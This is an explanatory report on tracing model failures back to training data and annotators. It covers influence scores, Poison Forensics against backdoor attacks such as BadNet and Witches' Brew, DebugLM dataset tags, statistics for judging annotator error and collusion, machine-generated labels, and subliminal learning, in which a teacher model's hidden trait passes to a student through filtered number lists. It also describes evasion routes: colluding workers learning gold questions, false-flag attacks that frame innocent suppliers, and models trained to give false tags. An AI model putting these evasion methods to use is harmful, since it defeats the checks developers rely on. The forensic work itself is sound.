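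The share of the top ten training examples that came from the right group varied widely. It reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but at most 51% for two other patterns and 30% for reflexive words such as "himself". For facts, the best figures were 35% on one body of text and 26% on another. For facts that link two names, such as Paris and France, 66% of the top-ranked Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one name and 19% mentioned both.

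Many of the other sentences were less directly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". So the low percentages don't mean the rest of the list was irrelevant. But an investigator would often not find the obvious culprits in the top ten. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence scores can misidentify the responsible data and lead to "unwarranted blame".

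### When many examples share responsibility

In the ten-image calculation, removing all three wrong labels would reduce the loss from 0.281 to zero. The three separate estimates add up to only half that reduction, because each is calculated with the other two wrong labels still in place. When a bad instruction affects hundreds of labels, each label can look fairly harmless even though together they cause the failure.

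Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how much such repetition hurts attribution. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When one document taught each fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. When 50 documents taught the same fact in different words, it found less than 10%. EK-FAC's score fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents with the same wording as the test questions reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. A keyword search did well throughout, because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

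Part of the problem came from averaging over every word in a document when only a few mattered. The standard loss made this worse because its gradient is small for words the model predicts confidently. If the model gives a word probability p, that gradient is (1 − p) times the gradient of an alternative loss, the negative log-odds, so at 99% confidence it is only 1% as large. Examples the model has learned thoroughly can therefore almost vanish from the ranking. In one setting, switching to the alternative loss and counting only the ten highest-scoring words or word pieces per document raised the share that one simple method found from 1% to 100%.

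Yu and colleagues also tested the new loss by retraining on a separate collection of facts. Removing the documents that standard TRAK ranked highest lowered the model's factual accuracy by 8%, compared with 40% when TRAK used the new loss. For EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30% to 46% when they used the new loss and counted only the top words, though counting only the top words never changed a result by more than six points.

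The list of suspected training examples therefore depends heavily on the method and its settings. TrackStar did best on facts in the tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, but it found fewer than 35% of the right documents in the invented-function task of Yu and colleagues, where EK-FAC did better. In a real investigation, nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so there is no simple way to choose between conflicting lists. Examples that rank highly under several methods and random seeds are probably safer to suspect.

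### When training has several stages

A chatbot goes through several stages of training, and a score calculated for one stage may not explain the finished product. The 2023 study of models with up to 52 billion parameters covered only the first stage. According to the paper, it could show which texts helped make the model able to give a response, but not why the final assistant gave that response rather than another. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the calculation across stages, but this requires the data and parameters from each one.

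The X-ray model could have the same problem. If the developer started from a general image model and then trained it on the 200,000 X-rays, a ranking of the X-rays would not reveal a weakness that came from the photographs used to train the general model.

### Poison Forensics

Bad examples often cause a failure together, so it can make sense to search for a group from the start. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that does this for data poisoning. The system needs the model, all its training data and the input that caused the failure.

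The system calculates a gradient for each training example that represents how the model would change if it had learned nothing from that example. It groups examples with similar gradients into two clusters. It then fine-tunes a copy of the model to forget one cluster and runs the failed input again. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, that cluster was not needed for the attack, and the system discards it. It repeats this process on the remaining examples until it cannot discard any more.

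In one test, the loss on the attacker's chosen answer started at 0.09. Unlearning an unpoisoned cluster of training examples lowered it to 0.02, while unlearning the poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91, so the two were easy to tell apart.

Shan and colleagues tried six attacks, with 1,000 failures for each combination of attack and dataset. In the table, precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the system flagged.

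| Attack | What the attacker altered | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Added a yellow square to images and gave them a false label | 99.1–99.5% | 98.9–99.1% |
| Trojan | Added an optimised trigger to faces and gave them a false label | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Physical backdoor | Gave a false label to photographs of people wearing particular glasses | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Made tiny changes to images but left the labels alone | 98.4–99.3% | 96.8–97.4% |
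| Witches' Brew | Made tiny changes to images but left the labels alone | 99.1–99.7% | 96.8–97.9% |
| Malware backdoor | Changed features of software files but left the labels alone | 99.2% | 98.2% |

A trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one machine. By comparison, influence functions had precision and recall below 69% on the smaller BadNet test. On the larger one, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

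A system with high precision can still flag many clean examples. The larger BadNet test used about 1.28 million images, 10% of them poisoned. At 99.1% precision and recall, the system would flag roughly 1,150 clean images.

The team also tried to defeat its own system. The most damaging countermeasure in its detailed results added 10,000 "helper" images that filled the gap between clean and poisoned data. This lowered precision from 99.8% to 94.1%, a larger drop than the "less than 4%" in the paper's overview. But the attack then worked only 21% of the time, and it stopped working with 15,000 helper images.

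A more serious threat is a "false flag" attack, in which someone crafts an input that makes the model fail in a way that leads the tracing system to blame an innocent data supplier. Shan and colleagues did not test this attack. They recommend that a person confirm the trace's result before anyone takes lasting action, and note that assigning blame also requires reliable provenance records.

It is unclear how well the system would handle honest mistakes. It correctly classified 100 ordinary errors per dataset as not caused by poisoning, but the experiments did not include a batch of labels made under a bad instruction. Such a batch might form its own cluster, but it might also be too similar to the correct images or too small, since the 250 wrong labels in the X-ray case are only 0.125% of the data.

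### DebugLM

The methods so far reconstruct the link between a failure and the training examples behind it after training. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this approach with building markers into the data or model beforehand, which gives more explicit answers but requires changes to training. *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of the second approach.

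The developer gives every dataset its own tag and trains the model on two versions of each example. One is the ordinary question and answer, and the other adds a debug marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Users see normal answers, but a developer who adds the debug marker to a question also gets a tag.

Mo and colleagues tested this on two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B. They fine-tuned the models on four datasets, covering fictional authors, medical questions, common misconceptions and harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning on a fifth, about hazardous knowledge. On new questions from these datasets, both models produced the right tag about 96% of the time. A much smaller model trained only to recognise the datasets did slightly better, at about 98%.

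DebugLM usually produced the right tag even when two datasets were converted to multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers, while methods that compared the answer with the training text failed. It also worked with more specific tags, including one for each of 199 fictional authors.

The tags can also block a dataset's effects. If the developer adds a dataset's tag along with the debug marker, the model refuses questions related to that dataset. In tests, it refused nearly all of these questions and almost none of the others. This could be a quick remedy during an investigation, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model retains whatever it learned from the dataset.

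A correct tag identifies the dataset behind an answer but not the specific example, because all the examples in a dataset, which may number in the thousands, share the same tag. Mo and colleagues chose to tag datasets rather than individual examples because complex behaviour often comes from the overall pattern of a dataset and developers usually filter or remove whole datasets.

The tests counted a tag as correct if it matched the dataset that the question came from, so a correct tag also doesn't show that the dataset caused the answer. Nobody retrained the model without that dataset to see whether the answer changed. The separate classifier's success suggests that much of the task is recognising which dataset a question resembles. If two vendors supplied similar medical answers but only one supplied bad ones, a tag could easily point to the wrong vendor.

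DebugLM also cannot help with a model that is already in use, because the tags have to be part of training. Mo and colleagues do not know whether it would scale to millions of overlapping sources, and they warn that someone could deliberately train a model to produce false tags.

### A thousand suspect X-rays

Suppose a model misses a collapsed lung, and investigators use an attribution method to find the 1,000 training images with the largest scores, positive or negative. Of these, 800 come from portable scanners. Only 5% of all the training images do, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 50.

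The list may contain so many portable images because the missed X-ray was itself portable, and similar images tend to affect the same parameters. To check this, the investigators should run the same method on portable X-rays that the model read correctly. If those lists also contain about 800 portable images, the count is weak evidence that portable images in the training data caused the failure.

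They should then separate the images by sign. Suppose 500 of the 800 contributed to the failure and the other 300 helped the model towards the right answer. Some or all of the 500 may still have correct labels. Koh and Liang describe a correctly labelled 7 that made the model less likely to recognise another 7, because the two looked very different to it. In the X-ray case, a healthy patient might have a fold of skin that resembles the edge of a collapsed lung. The label "normal" would be correct, but the image could still teach the model to ignore similar lines. Deleting it might help the model find the missed case but also cause false alarms in other patients.

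To find the wrong labels, radiologists would have to reread the 500 images, preferably without seeing the scores or the original labels. Suppose the subcontractor's instruction produced 250 wrong labels among the 10,000 portable images, and the radiologists find that 60 of the 500 were labelled "normal" but show a collapsed lung. The error rate is then 12% among the 500, compared with 2.5% among all portable images, so the ranking has made errors almost five times easier to find. But 440 of the 500 images have correct labels, and 190 of the 250 wrong labels are not on the list.

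The investigators may still be able to learn from the 60 errors what the wrong labels have in common, such as the same version of the instructions. They could then use the provenance records to find the other 190. After correcting all 250, they could train five models on the corrected labels and five on the original ones, using the same five random seeds for both. If only the models trained on corrected labels find the missed collapsed lungs, that is good evidence that the wrong labels caused the failure. This takes ten training runs instead of 200,000, but it does not show how much any one label mattered.

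## How can a bad label be attributed to an annotator, and error told from malice?

The provenance records list an annotator's code for each of the 1,000 most influential X-rays. Suppose investigators count the codes and find that A-0217 made 40 of the labels. An even split among 400 annotators would give each person 2.5. A-0217 made 16 times as many, but the investigators would find an innocent explanation in the set of images the vendor assigned to that person.

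### The 40 labels of A-0217

A-0217 labelled 500 images, the same as the average annotator, but 400 of them came from portable scanners. The influential list contains 800 of the 10,000 portable images, or 8%, and 200 of the 190,000 others, or about 0.1%. The expected number for A-0217 is therefore

400 × 0.08 + 100 × 0.001 ≈ 32

An annotator with this workload would reach 40 or more by chance alone about one time in twelve. If 25 annotators had each labelled 400 portable images, about two would reach 40 without doing anything unusual. The real spread is probably wider, because images from the same batch look alike and tend to be influential together.

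An influential label can also be correct. Of the 800 portable images on the list, 500 contributed to the failure, and radiologists found that 60 of those had the wrong label. If A-0217's labels follow the same pattern, about 25 of the 40 contributed to the failure and only three of those are wrong, so the investigators have to re-read the images before they blame anyone.

An experiment with preference labels shows why suspect labels should be re-read before anyone blames an annotator. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) reversed 4% to 7% of the labels in sets of 15,000 comparisons, so that longer or more flattering answers won. Influence scores found the reversed labels better than GPT-4o or several standard methods for spotting outliers. The team then applied the scores to the original labels and asked people to re-read 100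 that were flagged. The reviewers judged 47 of them to be wrong, so blaming the annotators for all 100 would have been a mistake in most cases.

For A-0217, the radiologists should also re-read a random sample of the other 460 labels, and a sample from colleagues who labeled similar images. The 40 labels are on the list because of their estimated effect on one failure, so they are a poor guide to how well A-0217 usually labels images.

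To test whether someone's wrong labels caused the failure, an investigator can remove everything that person contributed and see whether the failure goes away. *UTrace* (2024) describes an earlier system, Camel, that does this by making the model unlearn one contributor's data at a time. Camel works well against a single malicious contributor, but less well when an attacker spreads bad data over several. A bad instruction would cause the same difficulty by spreading errors over many annotators. If 25 annotators each made ten of the 250 wrong labels, the test would probably implicate none of them.

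A similar method exists for federated learning, in which contributors keep their data and share only their updates to the model. According to *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), the operator has to store these updates from some rounds of training, so it must plan for an investigation before anything goes wrong.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

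When several people have labelled the same images, investigators can estimate each person's error rate without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene proposed the standard method in 1979. They were trying to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019).

The method describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each label for each true category. With only two labels, two numbers are enough, sensitivity and specificity, and *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) uses this form. Sensitivity is the share of collapsed lungs the annotator finds, and specificity is the share of images without one that the annotator marks as normal.

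Suppose 10% of a set of X-rays show a collapsed lung, and three people read one of them:

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.95 | Yes |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | No |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9 | Yes |

If the lung has collapsed, A and C are right and B has missed it. If it hasn't, A and C have raised false alarms and B is right. The probability of each combination, including the 10% prevalence, is

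collapsed: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.0288

not collapsed: 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.00405

The probability of a collapsed lung is therefore 0.0288 / (0.0288 + 0.00405), or about 88%. A majority vote gives the same answer here, but it counts all readers as equally good. If B and C said yes and A said no, the vote would still be two to one for a collapsed lung, but the probability would be only 36%.

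In practice nobody knows the error rates at the start, so the method alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out. The first step is the calculation above, done for every image with provisional error rates. The second uses the resulting probabilities to update the error rates. This X-ray counts as 0.88 of a collapsed lung that B missed and 0.12 of a normal image that B read correctly. B's new sensitivity is

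(sum of the probabilities for images where B said yes) / (sum of the probabilities for all images B read)

The procedure updates the prevalence in a similar way. It commonly starts from the majority vote and repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing. It can stop at a solution that no small change would improve but that isn't the best possible fit.

None of this works when each image has only one label, as in the X-ray dataset. Each annotator's labels then give one number, the share of images marked "yes", but there are three unknowns: prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. Suppose 5% of the images show a collapsed lung and the annotator says yes to 5% of them. The annotator could be perfect, or could have missed 40% of the collapsed lungs and raised false alarms on about 2% of the other images. Two annotators per image give three independent frequencies and five unknowns. Three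 give seven of each, so at least three annotators are needed without outside information.

Even three readings may give little information about one annotator when the disease is rare. About 5% of the portable images show a collapsed lung, so A-0217 probably saw 20 of those. If A-0217 missed 10 of them, the estimated sensitivity is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 73%.

Where human labels are scarce, a developer can treat a classifier as another annotator, as *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes. This may not help if the classifier learned from the suspect labels, since it could repeat their mistakes.

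The method also relies on annotators making their mistakes independently of one another. They don't if some images are hard for everybody. A later model called GLAD allows for this by giving each annotator an ability α and each image a score β that is higher for easier images. The chance of a correct label is

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

An annotator with an ability of 2 would be right 95% of the time on an image with β = 1.5, but only 60% of the time on one with β = 0.2. Someone who received mostly difficult images could therefore look careless under the simpler model.

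Shared instructions cause a worse problem. If A, B and C all mark a blurred collapsed lung as normal because of the sharp-edge rule, the method would use the error rates in the table to estimate the chance of a collapsed lung at only about 0.1%.

### Gold questions

A gold question is an item with a known answer that a vendor mixes into an annotator's ordinary work. It can reveal mistakes even when nobody else labels the annotator's other items.

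Gold questions catch widespread carelessness fairly well and rare sabotage badly. Suppose the vendor hides 25 of them among A-0217's 500 images, and A-0217 deliberately mislabels a random 1% of all images. The chance that none of the gold questions is affected is

0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78

The vendor would therefore miss the sabotage 78% of the time. Reducing the miss rate to 5% would take about 300 gold questions, more than half of the images.

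A wrong answer to a gold question is also weak evidence of bad intent. An honest annotator who mislabels 5% of images has a 72% chance (1 − 0.95²⁵) of missing at least one of the 25 gold questions. The saboteur would have a 22% chance if all their other labels were correct.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models carelessness as a mixture of attention and guessing. Someone who pays attention 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of two answers at random would get 90% of clear-cut questions right. The paper recommends using a few tens to a hundred gold questions, whose answers are certain and which should look like the rest of the work so that annotators don't treat them differently.

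The team tested this advice with 90 annotators who compared chatbot answers. Some gold questions were ordinary comparisons for which a reward model strongly favoured one answer. Others were obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Annotators who got all the ordinary-looking gold questions right did better on the rest of the task than those who missed any. This gap was larger than the one for the obvious checks.

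If the answers to test X-rays must be known for certain, the easiest images to choose are those showing large, sharp-edged collapsed lungs, but every annotator who followed the bad instruction would pass that test. A useful set would also need blurred cases, with CT scans to confirm the answers.

Annotators may also adjust their effort to the test. If they receive a bonus for passing, they have an incentive to work just hard enough to pass, so many will end up close to the threshold, where passing depends largely on luck. Liu and colleagues calculate that the variance of the outcome then falls, at best, in proportion to 1/√(n log n) as the number of gold questions n grows. Going from 25 to 100 questions reduces it by a factor of only about 2.4. If effort were fixed, the variance would fall exponentially.

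### Collusion and selective sabotage

Gold questions work only while annotators cannot recognise them. Because vendors have few and reuse them, workers who compare notes can learn which ones they are. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, simulated this using logs from a real platform. When every worker took part, they did far less work and still averaged above the 70% pass mark on gold questions, but when only 10% took part, they saved almost no time. In a separate experiment, people who knew which questions were probably gold spent longer on those but did not neglect the others. Workers may therefore be less tempted to neglect the other questions in practice than in theory, though those under strict time limits might behave differently.

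Another way to detect collusion is to compare annotators with each other. If two people are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and make independent mistakes, they should agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. If they agree on 95%, they must be making many of the same mistakes.

Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, developed a method that looks for such patterns across all pairs of annotators and sorts them into two groups. It needs one annotator known to be honest, or an honest majority, to identify which group is honest. They tested it in simulations with 60 annotators and 5,000 items, in which colluders all gave the same wrong answer on a chosen share of items.

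When the colluders answered everything else correctly, the new method identified them almost perfectly. On the same data, the accuracy of Dawid and Skene's method fell quickly to about 50% as the number of colluders rose. When colluders imitated the mistakes of ordinary annotators on the remaining items, the new method found them only if they were numerous or corrupted a large share of the data. With 30% of annotators colluding on a small share of items, it put everyone in one group and detected no colluders.

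That is discouraging for tracing a backdoor, because a competent saboteur would corrupt as few labels as possible and do good work otherwise. The method could also flag the wrong people in the X-ray case. Annotators who all mark blurred cases as normal because of version 2.3 would agree with each other more often than if their mistakes were independent, as colluders do.

People who don't look at the images are easier to find. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) distinguishes spammers, who answer without effort, from adversaries, who give wrong answers on purpose. A spammer's answers follow the same distribution whatever the true label is. Someone who clicks "normal" on every portable image would be right 95% of the time but have a sensitivity of zero, so a vendor that checks only overall accuracy could easily mistake them for a good annotator.

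Bad labels can come from a handful of people. In *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (2020), crowd workers judged which of two chatbot replies was better. A review found 54 cases in which a worker had picked the clearly worse reply, and all 54 came from the same seven workers. On average, these seven agreed with other annotators less often than chance would predict, whereas random clicking should produce roughly chance-level agreement. Some of them may have misunderstood which option to select, and some may have chosen bad replies deliberately, but it is impossible to tell which from the labels alone.

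### How many of the accused would be guilty?

Suppose somebody invents a much better test. It flags 95% of malicious annotators and only 2% of honest ones, and two of the 400 people who labelled the X-rays are malicious. The expected numbers are

malicious and flagged: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9

honest and flagged: 398 × 0.02 ≈ 8.0

Only 1.9 of the 9.9 people flagged are malicious, or about 19%. Roughly eight honest people would be under suspicion, even though the test classifies 98% of all annotators correctly. For 90% of those flagged to be malicious, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.05%.

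If a second test were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, on average 1.8 malicious annotators and 0.16 honest ones would fail both, so 92% of those who failed both would be malicious. But two statistical tests on the same labels are unlikely to be independent, because an honest annotator with unusually difficult images could fail both for that reason. Login records or messages would make a better second test.

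The figure of two in 400 is invented, and a real investigator would not know the true one. If nobody is malicious, everyone the test flags is innocent. A flag therefore justifies re-reading someone's work, but not dismissing them or giving their name to a court.

### Four explanations for the same wrong label

A wrong "normal" label looks the same whether the annotator was careless, followed a bad rule, held a defensible opinion or wanted to do harm. To tell these causes apart, investigators need many labels and some evidence besides the labels.

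| Explanation | Pattern in the labels | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Scattered mistakes, some on easy images, and different answers when the same image comes back | Very short reading times, long shifts, pay that punishes slow work |
| Bad instructions | The same mistake by everyone who used one version, starting and ending with that version | The text of the instructions and any questions that annotators asked about them |
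| Reasonable disagreement | The same answer when the image comes back | An explanation that other experts accept |
| Malice | Mistakes on one kind of image or with one trigger, and good work elsewhere | Payments, messages, or links between accounts |

Suppose the radiologists re-read all 400 of A-0217's portable images and find 20 collapsed lungs, ten with a sharp edge and ten with a blurred edge. A-0217 missed all the blurred cases and none of the sharp ones. If the misses had nothing to do with the edge, the chance of this pattern would be 1 in 184,756. Random carelessness is therefore a poor explanation, although a tired reader would also miss more of the blurred cases.

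The pattern also fits malice, so the next step is to compare versions of the instructions. If A-0217 marked blurred cases correctly under version 2.2 and stopped under version 2.3, and colleagues did the same, the instruction explains the mistakes. The annotators' labels are unlikely to show whether whoever wrote the instruction was careless or malicious. If the colleagues found the blurred cases under version 2.3 and A-0217 did not, investigators would have reason to look more closely at A-0217 and to check whether somebody else was using the account.

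In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from reasonable disagreement by asking annotators for their reasons. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if the annotator who chose it no longer accepted any of the explanations they had given for it.

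In one pair of sentences, the first says that the price of newspaper preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled the pair a contradiction because the first sentence gives the price in cents. The same annotator later rejected that explanation, although two of the other three annotators accepted it.

By this standard, 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) contained at least one error. That rate is probably higher than usual because the team chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. After the team removed the errors, the items still had 1.5 labels on average. Much of the disagreement therefore did not come from mistakes that annotators would admit to.

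Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether software could find the errors. The 100 labels that GPT-4 ranked as most suspicious included 46 errors. The top 100 included 47 errors when ranked using the other annotators' judgements, and about 24 when ranked by the best method based on how a model learned the labels. A random 100 would have included about 15. GPT-4 is now an old model, so current ones may do better.

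The first round took each annotator about 26 hours, or three minutes per item, compared with nine seconds for A-0217's reading. A vendor could afford that only for a sample. The method also depends on honest answers in the second round, which a saboteur has no reason to give.

### When disagreement is not an error

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir and colleagues argue that items often have no single right answer, though the search for bad annotators depends on there being one. They criticise what they call the "noisy sensor" fallacy, in which researchers treat annotators as faulty instruments and use statistics to remove their disagreements. In their view, disagreement often reflects real differences in experience, and a majority vote removes the views of minorities.

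In one study, changing who sat on the panel that judged online comments altered 14% of the decisions about which were toxic. In another, about hate speech in conflict zones, disagreement reached 71%. Some workers reportedly suppress their own view and guess what the client wants, because a rejected answer means no pay. Gold questions would add to that pressure if the "known" answer is only the client's opinion.

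Sincere disagreement among annotators affects accusations as well as data quality. Suppose 30% of annotators sincerely find a certain kind of joke offensive and the rest do not. Dawid and Skene's method, which allows one true label per item, would probably assign the 30% a high error rate on such jokes. They might even look like colluders, because they agree with each other and consistently differ from the majority.

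Careful people can disagree widely. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, asked four committed computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and unlimited time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect, their agreement ranged from −12 to 27, depending on the aspect they rated and the models they compared. So low agreement on such questions does not reliably indicate bad work. A saboteur could hide by voting only on questions where people normally disagree.

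Zhao and colleagues tested how bad votes affect model rankings, using data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models. Replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two of three models by five places. They suggest asking voters for reasons and judging each person by how they rank models across many votes instead of by any single choice.

Some inconsistent answers may not express an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite decades of research in which people answered questions they had no settled view on. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from preference data, the majority's judgement about harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing such annotators can therefore change the values a model learns, so a developer should record whom it removed and why. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that the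 usual quality checks, including re-annotation under better guidelines, are hard to apply to preferences because preferences have no correct label to check against.

The argument is weaker for tasks where someone can check the answer later. Munir and colleagues tie their conclusion about the "correct" label to subjective areas such as safety, toxicity and identity. Whether a patient's lung has collapsed is a matter of fact, and a CT scan taken at about the same time will usually settle it. If two radiologists disagree about the X-ray, at least one is wrong, even if both made a reasonable judgement from a blurred image. Their disagreement is still useful because it identifies an image to check against a scan or show to another reader.

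Checks can also be faulty. Munir and colleagues cite research that found hidden clues in medical reference data, such as hospital logos that a model could use as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Someone also has to read a CT scan, and the scan may show a small pocket of air that nobody could have seen on the X-ray. The label should then be corrected to "collapsed lung", but the original annotator did nothing wrong.

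## Who is the annotator when a model or a program made the label?

Gold questions, confusion matrices and written explanations were designed for human labels. Much training data now comes from machine annotators, meaning programs or models that assign labels. The developer uses these openly, unlike a human annotator who secretly asks a chatbot. Investigators can't interview software about a label, so they need other facts about the software and the name of someone who decided to use it.

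| What made the label | What to record in place of an annotator's code | Who can answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written by engineers | Version of the code and of any word list or database it uses | The engineer who wrote the rule and the expert who advised on it |
| A model that chooses between labels | Exact model version, full prompt, any written principles in it, and sampling settings | The team that chose the model and wrote the prompt |
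| A model that writes whole examples | The same, plus the source of each question and every later filter | The team that generated the data, often at another company |
| An automatic grader | Version of the test suite or reward model, and the score for each answer | The team that defined the reward |

### Rules written by engineers

Stanford DAWN's 2018 blog post *Using Provenance to Debug Training Data for Software 2.0* is an early statement of the problem. It concerns training sets that engineers label with rules of thumb because labelling by hand would take too long. The software that labelled the NIH chest X-rays from radiologists' reports worked similarly. Mistakes in such labels are often systematic.

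The post describes four levels of information about a label. At the lowest level, a developer has only the final label. At the second, the developer has the label from each rule and can estimate each rule's accuracy from the disagreements between the rules. At the third, the developer also knows what each rule relies on, such as a particular database. At the highest, the developer has the code and can correct the rules themselves.

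Knowing what the rules rely on matters because rules with a shared source, like annotators with the same instructions, can make the same mistakes. Suppose three rules each label reports correctly 80% of the time, half the reports describe a collapsed lung, and all three rules label one report "collapsed lung". That label has about a 98% chance of being correct if the rules' mistakes are independent, but only an 80% chance if the rules use the same word list and always agree.

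In Stanford DAWN's preliminary tests, more information almost always led to a better model, but on a mammogram dataset a lower level of information did as well as a higher one. Someone investigating one failure would probably still want the code. If the sharp-edge instruction in the X-ray case had been a line of code, its version history would usually show which engineer wrote it and when. The engineer may have faithfully coded what a radiologist said, so the record should name the radiologist too.

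### Labels and examples from other models

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its model family, documents machine-made data in unusual detail. The first fine-tuning stage of the family's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used about 2.27 million examples. Many of the questions came from earlier public datasets, and models from other organizations, mainly Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1, wrote nearly all the reasoning and answers.

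The next stage used preference data covering 200,000 prompts. The Olmo team had Qwen3 32B write the answer marked as better and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B write the one marked as worse. Nobody judged the answers, so each label rests on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better, which must sometimes be false. Alibaba made both models but had no part in the decision to label answers this way, so the Olmo team is responsible for it.

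NVIDIA breaks down the roughly 30 million samples in its Llama-Nemotron post-training dataset by the model that produced them. One 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Qwen-2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, produced 19.8 million, or about two-thirds. These figures come from developers that publish their data, and there is no comparable count for the industry as a whole. Some developers also use synthetic text from the start of training. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a 600-million-parameter model trained only on synthetic text, which beat two similar models trained on web data and documents by 16–17 points on multiple-choice tests.

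Developers record the source with varying precision. The model card (a summary document that accompanies a model) for Nemotron 3 Ultra lists the models that generated its synthetic pre-training datasets (NVIDIA, 2026). For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, NVIDIA gives the labelling method as "Hybrid: Automated, Manually-Labeled, Synthetic", so an investigator can't tell from this description whether a person made any particular label.

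### Automatic graders

In reinforcement learning, the label is a score for an answer the model has just written. *Olmo 3* describes a version of this stage that uses roughly 100,000 prompts. Programs compare mathematical answers with known solutions, run code against tests and check whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit. For ordinary conversation, another model judges the answer.

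A model may also write the tests. While preparing the fine-tuning data, the Olmo team had QwQ-32B write up to 16 programs for each coding task and kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. If a test was wrong, a faulty program could enter the training data with a record that it had passed. The record therefore needs to include the tests and the name of the model that wrote them.

Scores are easy to lose because they are produced during training and may never be added to a dataset. In the goblin case, OpenAI could compare rewards only because it had the model's training outputs. It also described how a rewarded habit can spread when developers reuse those outputs as fine-tuning examples. These examples look like any other model-written text in the later dataset, so investigators may never connect them with the reward that encouraged the habit unless each example's record identifies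 the training run it came from.

### How a trait can pass through unrelated data

Developers usually clean machine-made data by looking for unwanted content. NVIDIA found that some of the models it used as teachers occasionally favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives, and it removed such outputs with keyword and pattern filters. Research on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, suggests that this kind of filtering can leave the cause of such behaviour in the data.

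*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) describes the standard subliminal learning experiment. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt such as "You love owls", then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any response that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune a student, another copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the owl prompt. Finally, they ask the student in many different ways what its favourite animal is.

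In one of their experiments, the teacher had a preference for cats and the student trained on 25,800 number sequences. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time when trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and 3% of the time when training adjusted all the model's parameters. LoRA leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how many independent changes it can make, and here the rank was one, the lowest possible.

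Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA. In their tests, it peaked at a middle rank and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Feng and colleagues showed that the peak came from using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks had the strongest effect. With 500,000 sequences, the cat preference also passed strongly to a student when they trained all its parameters.

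Nief and colleagues' finding about system prompts still stands. One of their student models named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. The rate before training was 8.9%. An auditor who tests a model with the wrong system prompt could therefore miss an inherited trait.

### Does the student have to be related to the teacher?

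The original experiments found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. They measured the average shift v that the trait prompt causes in the teacher's internal activations h, over many number prompts x:

v = average of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

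Training on the numbers produced a similar shift in the student. When the researchers removed v from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. The same shift affects number choices differently in different models, so a student from another model family gets little useful signal from the teacher's numbers.

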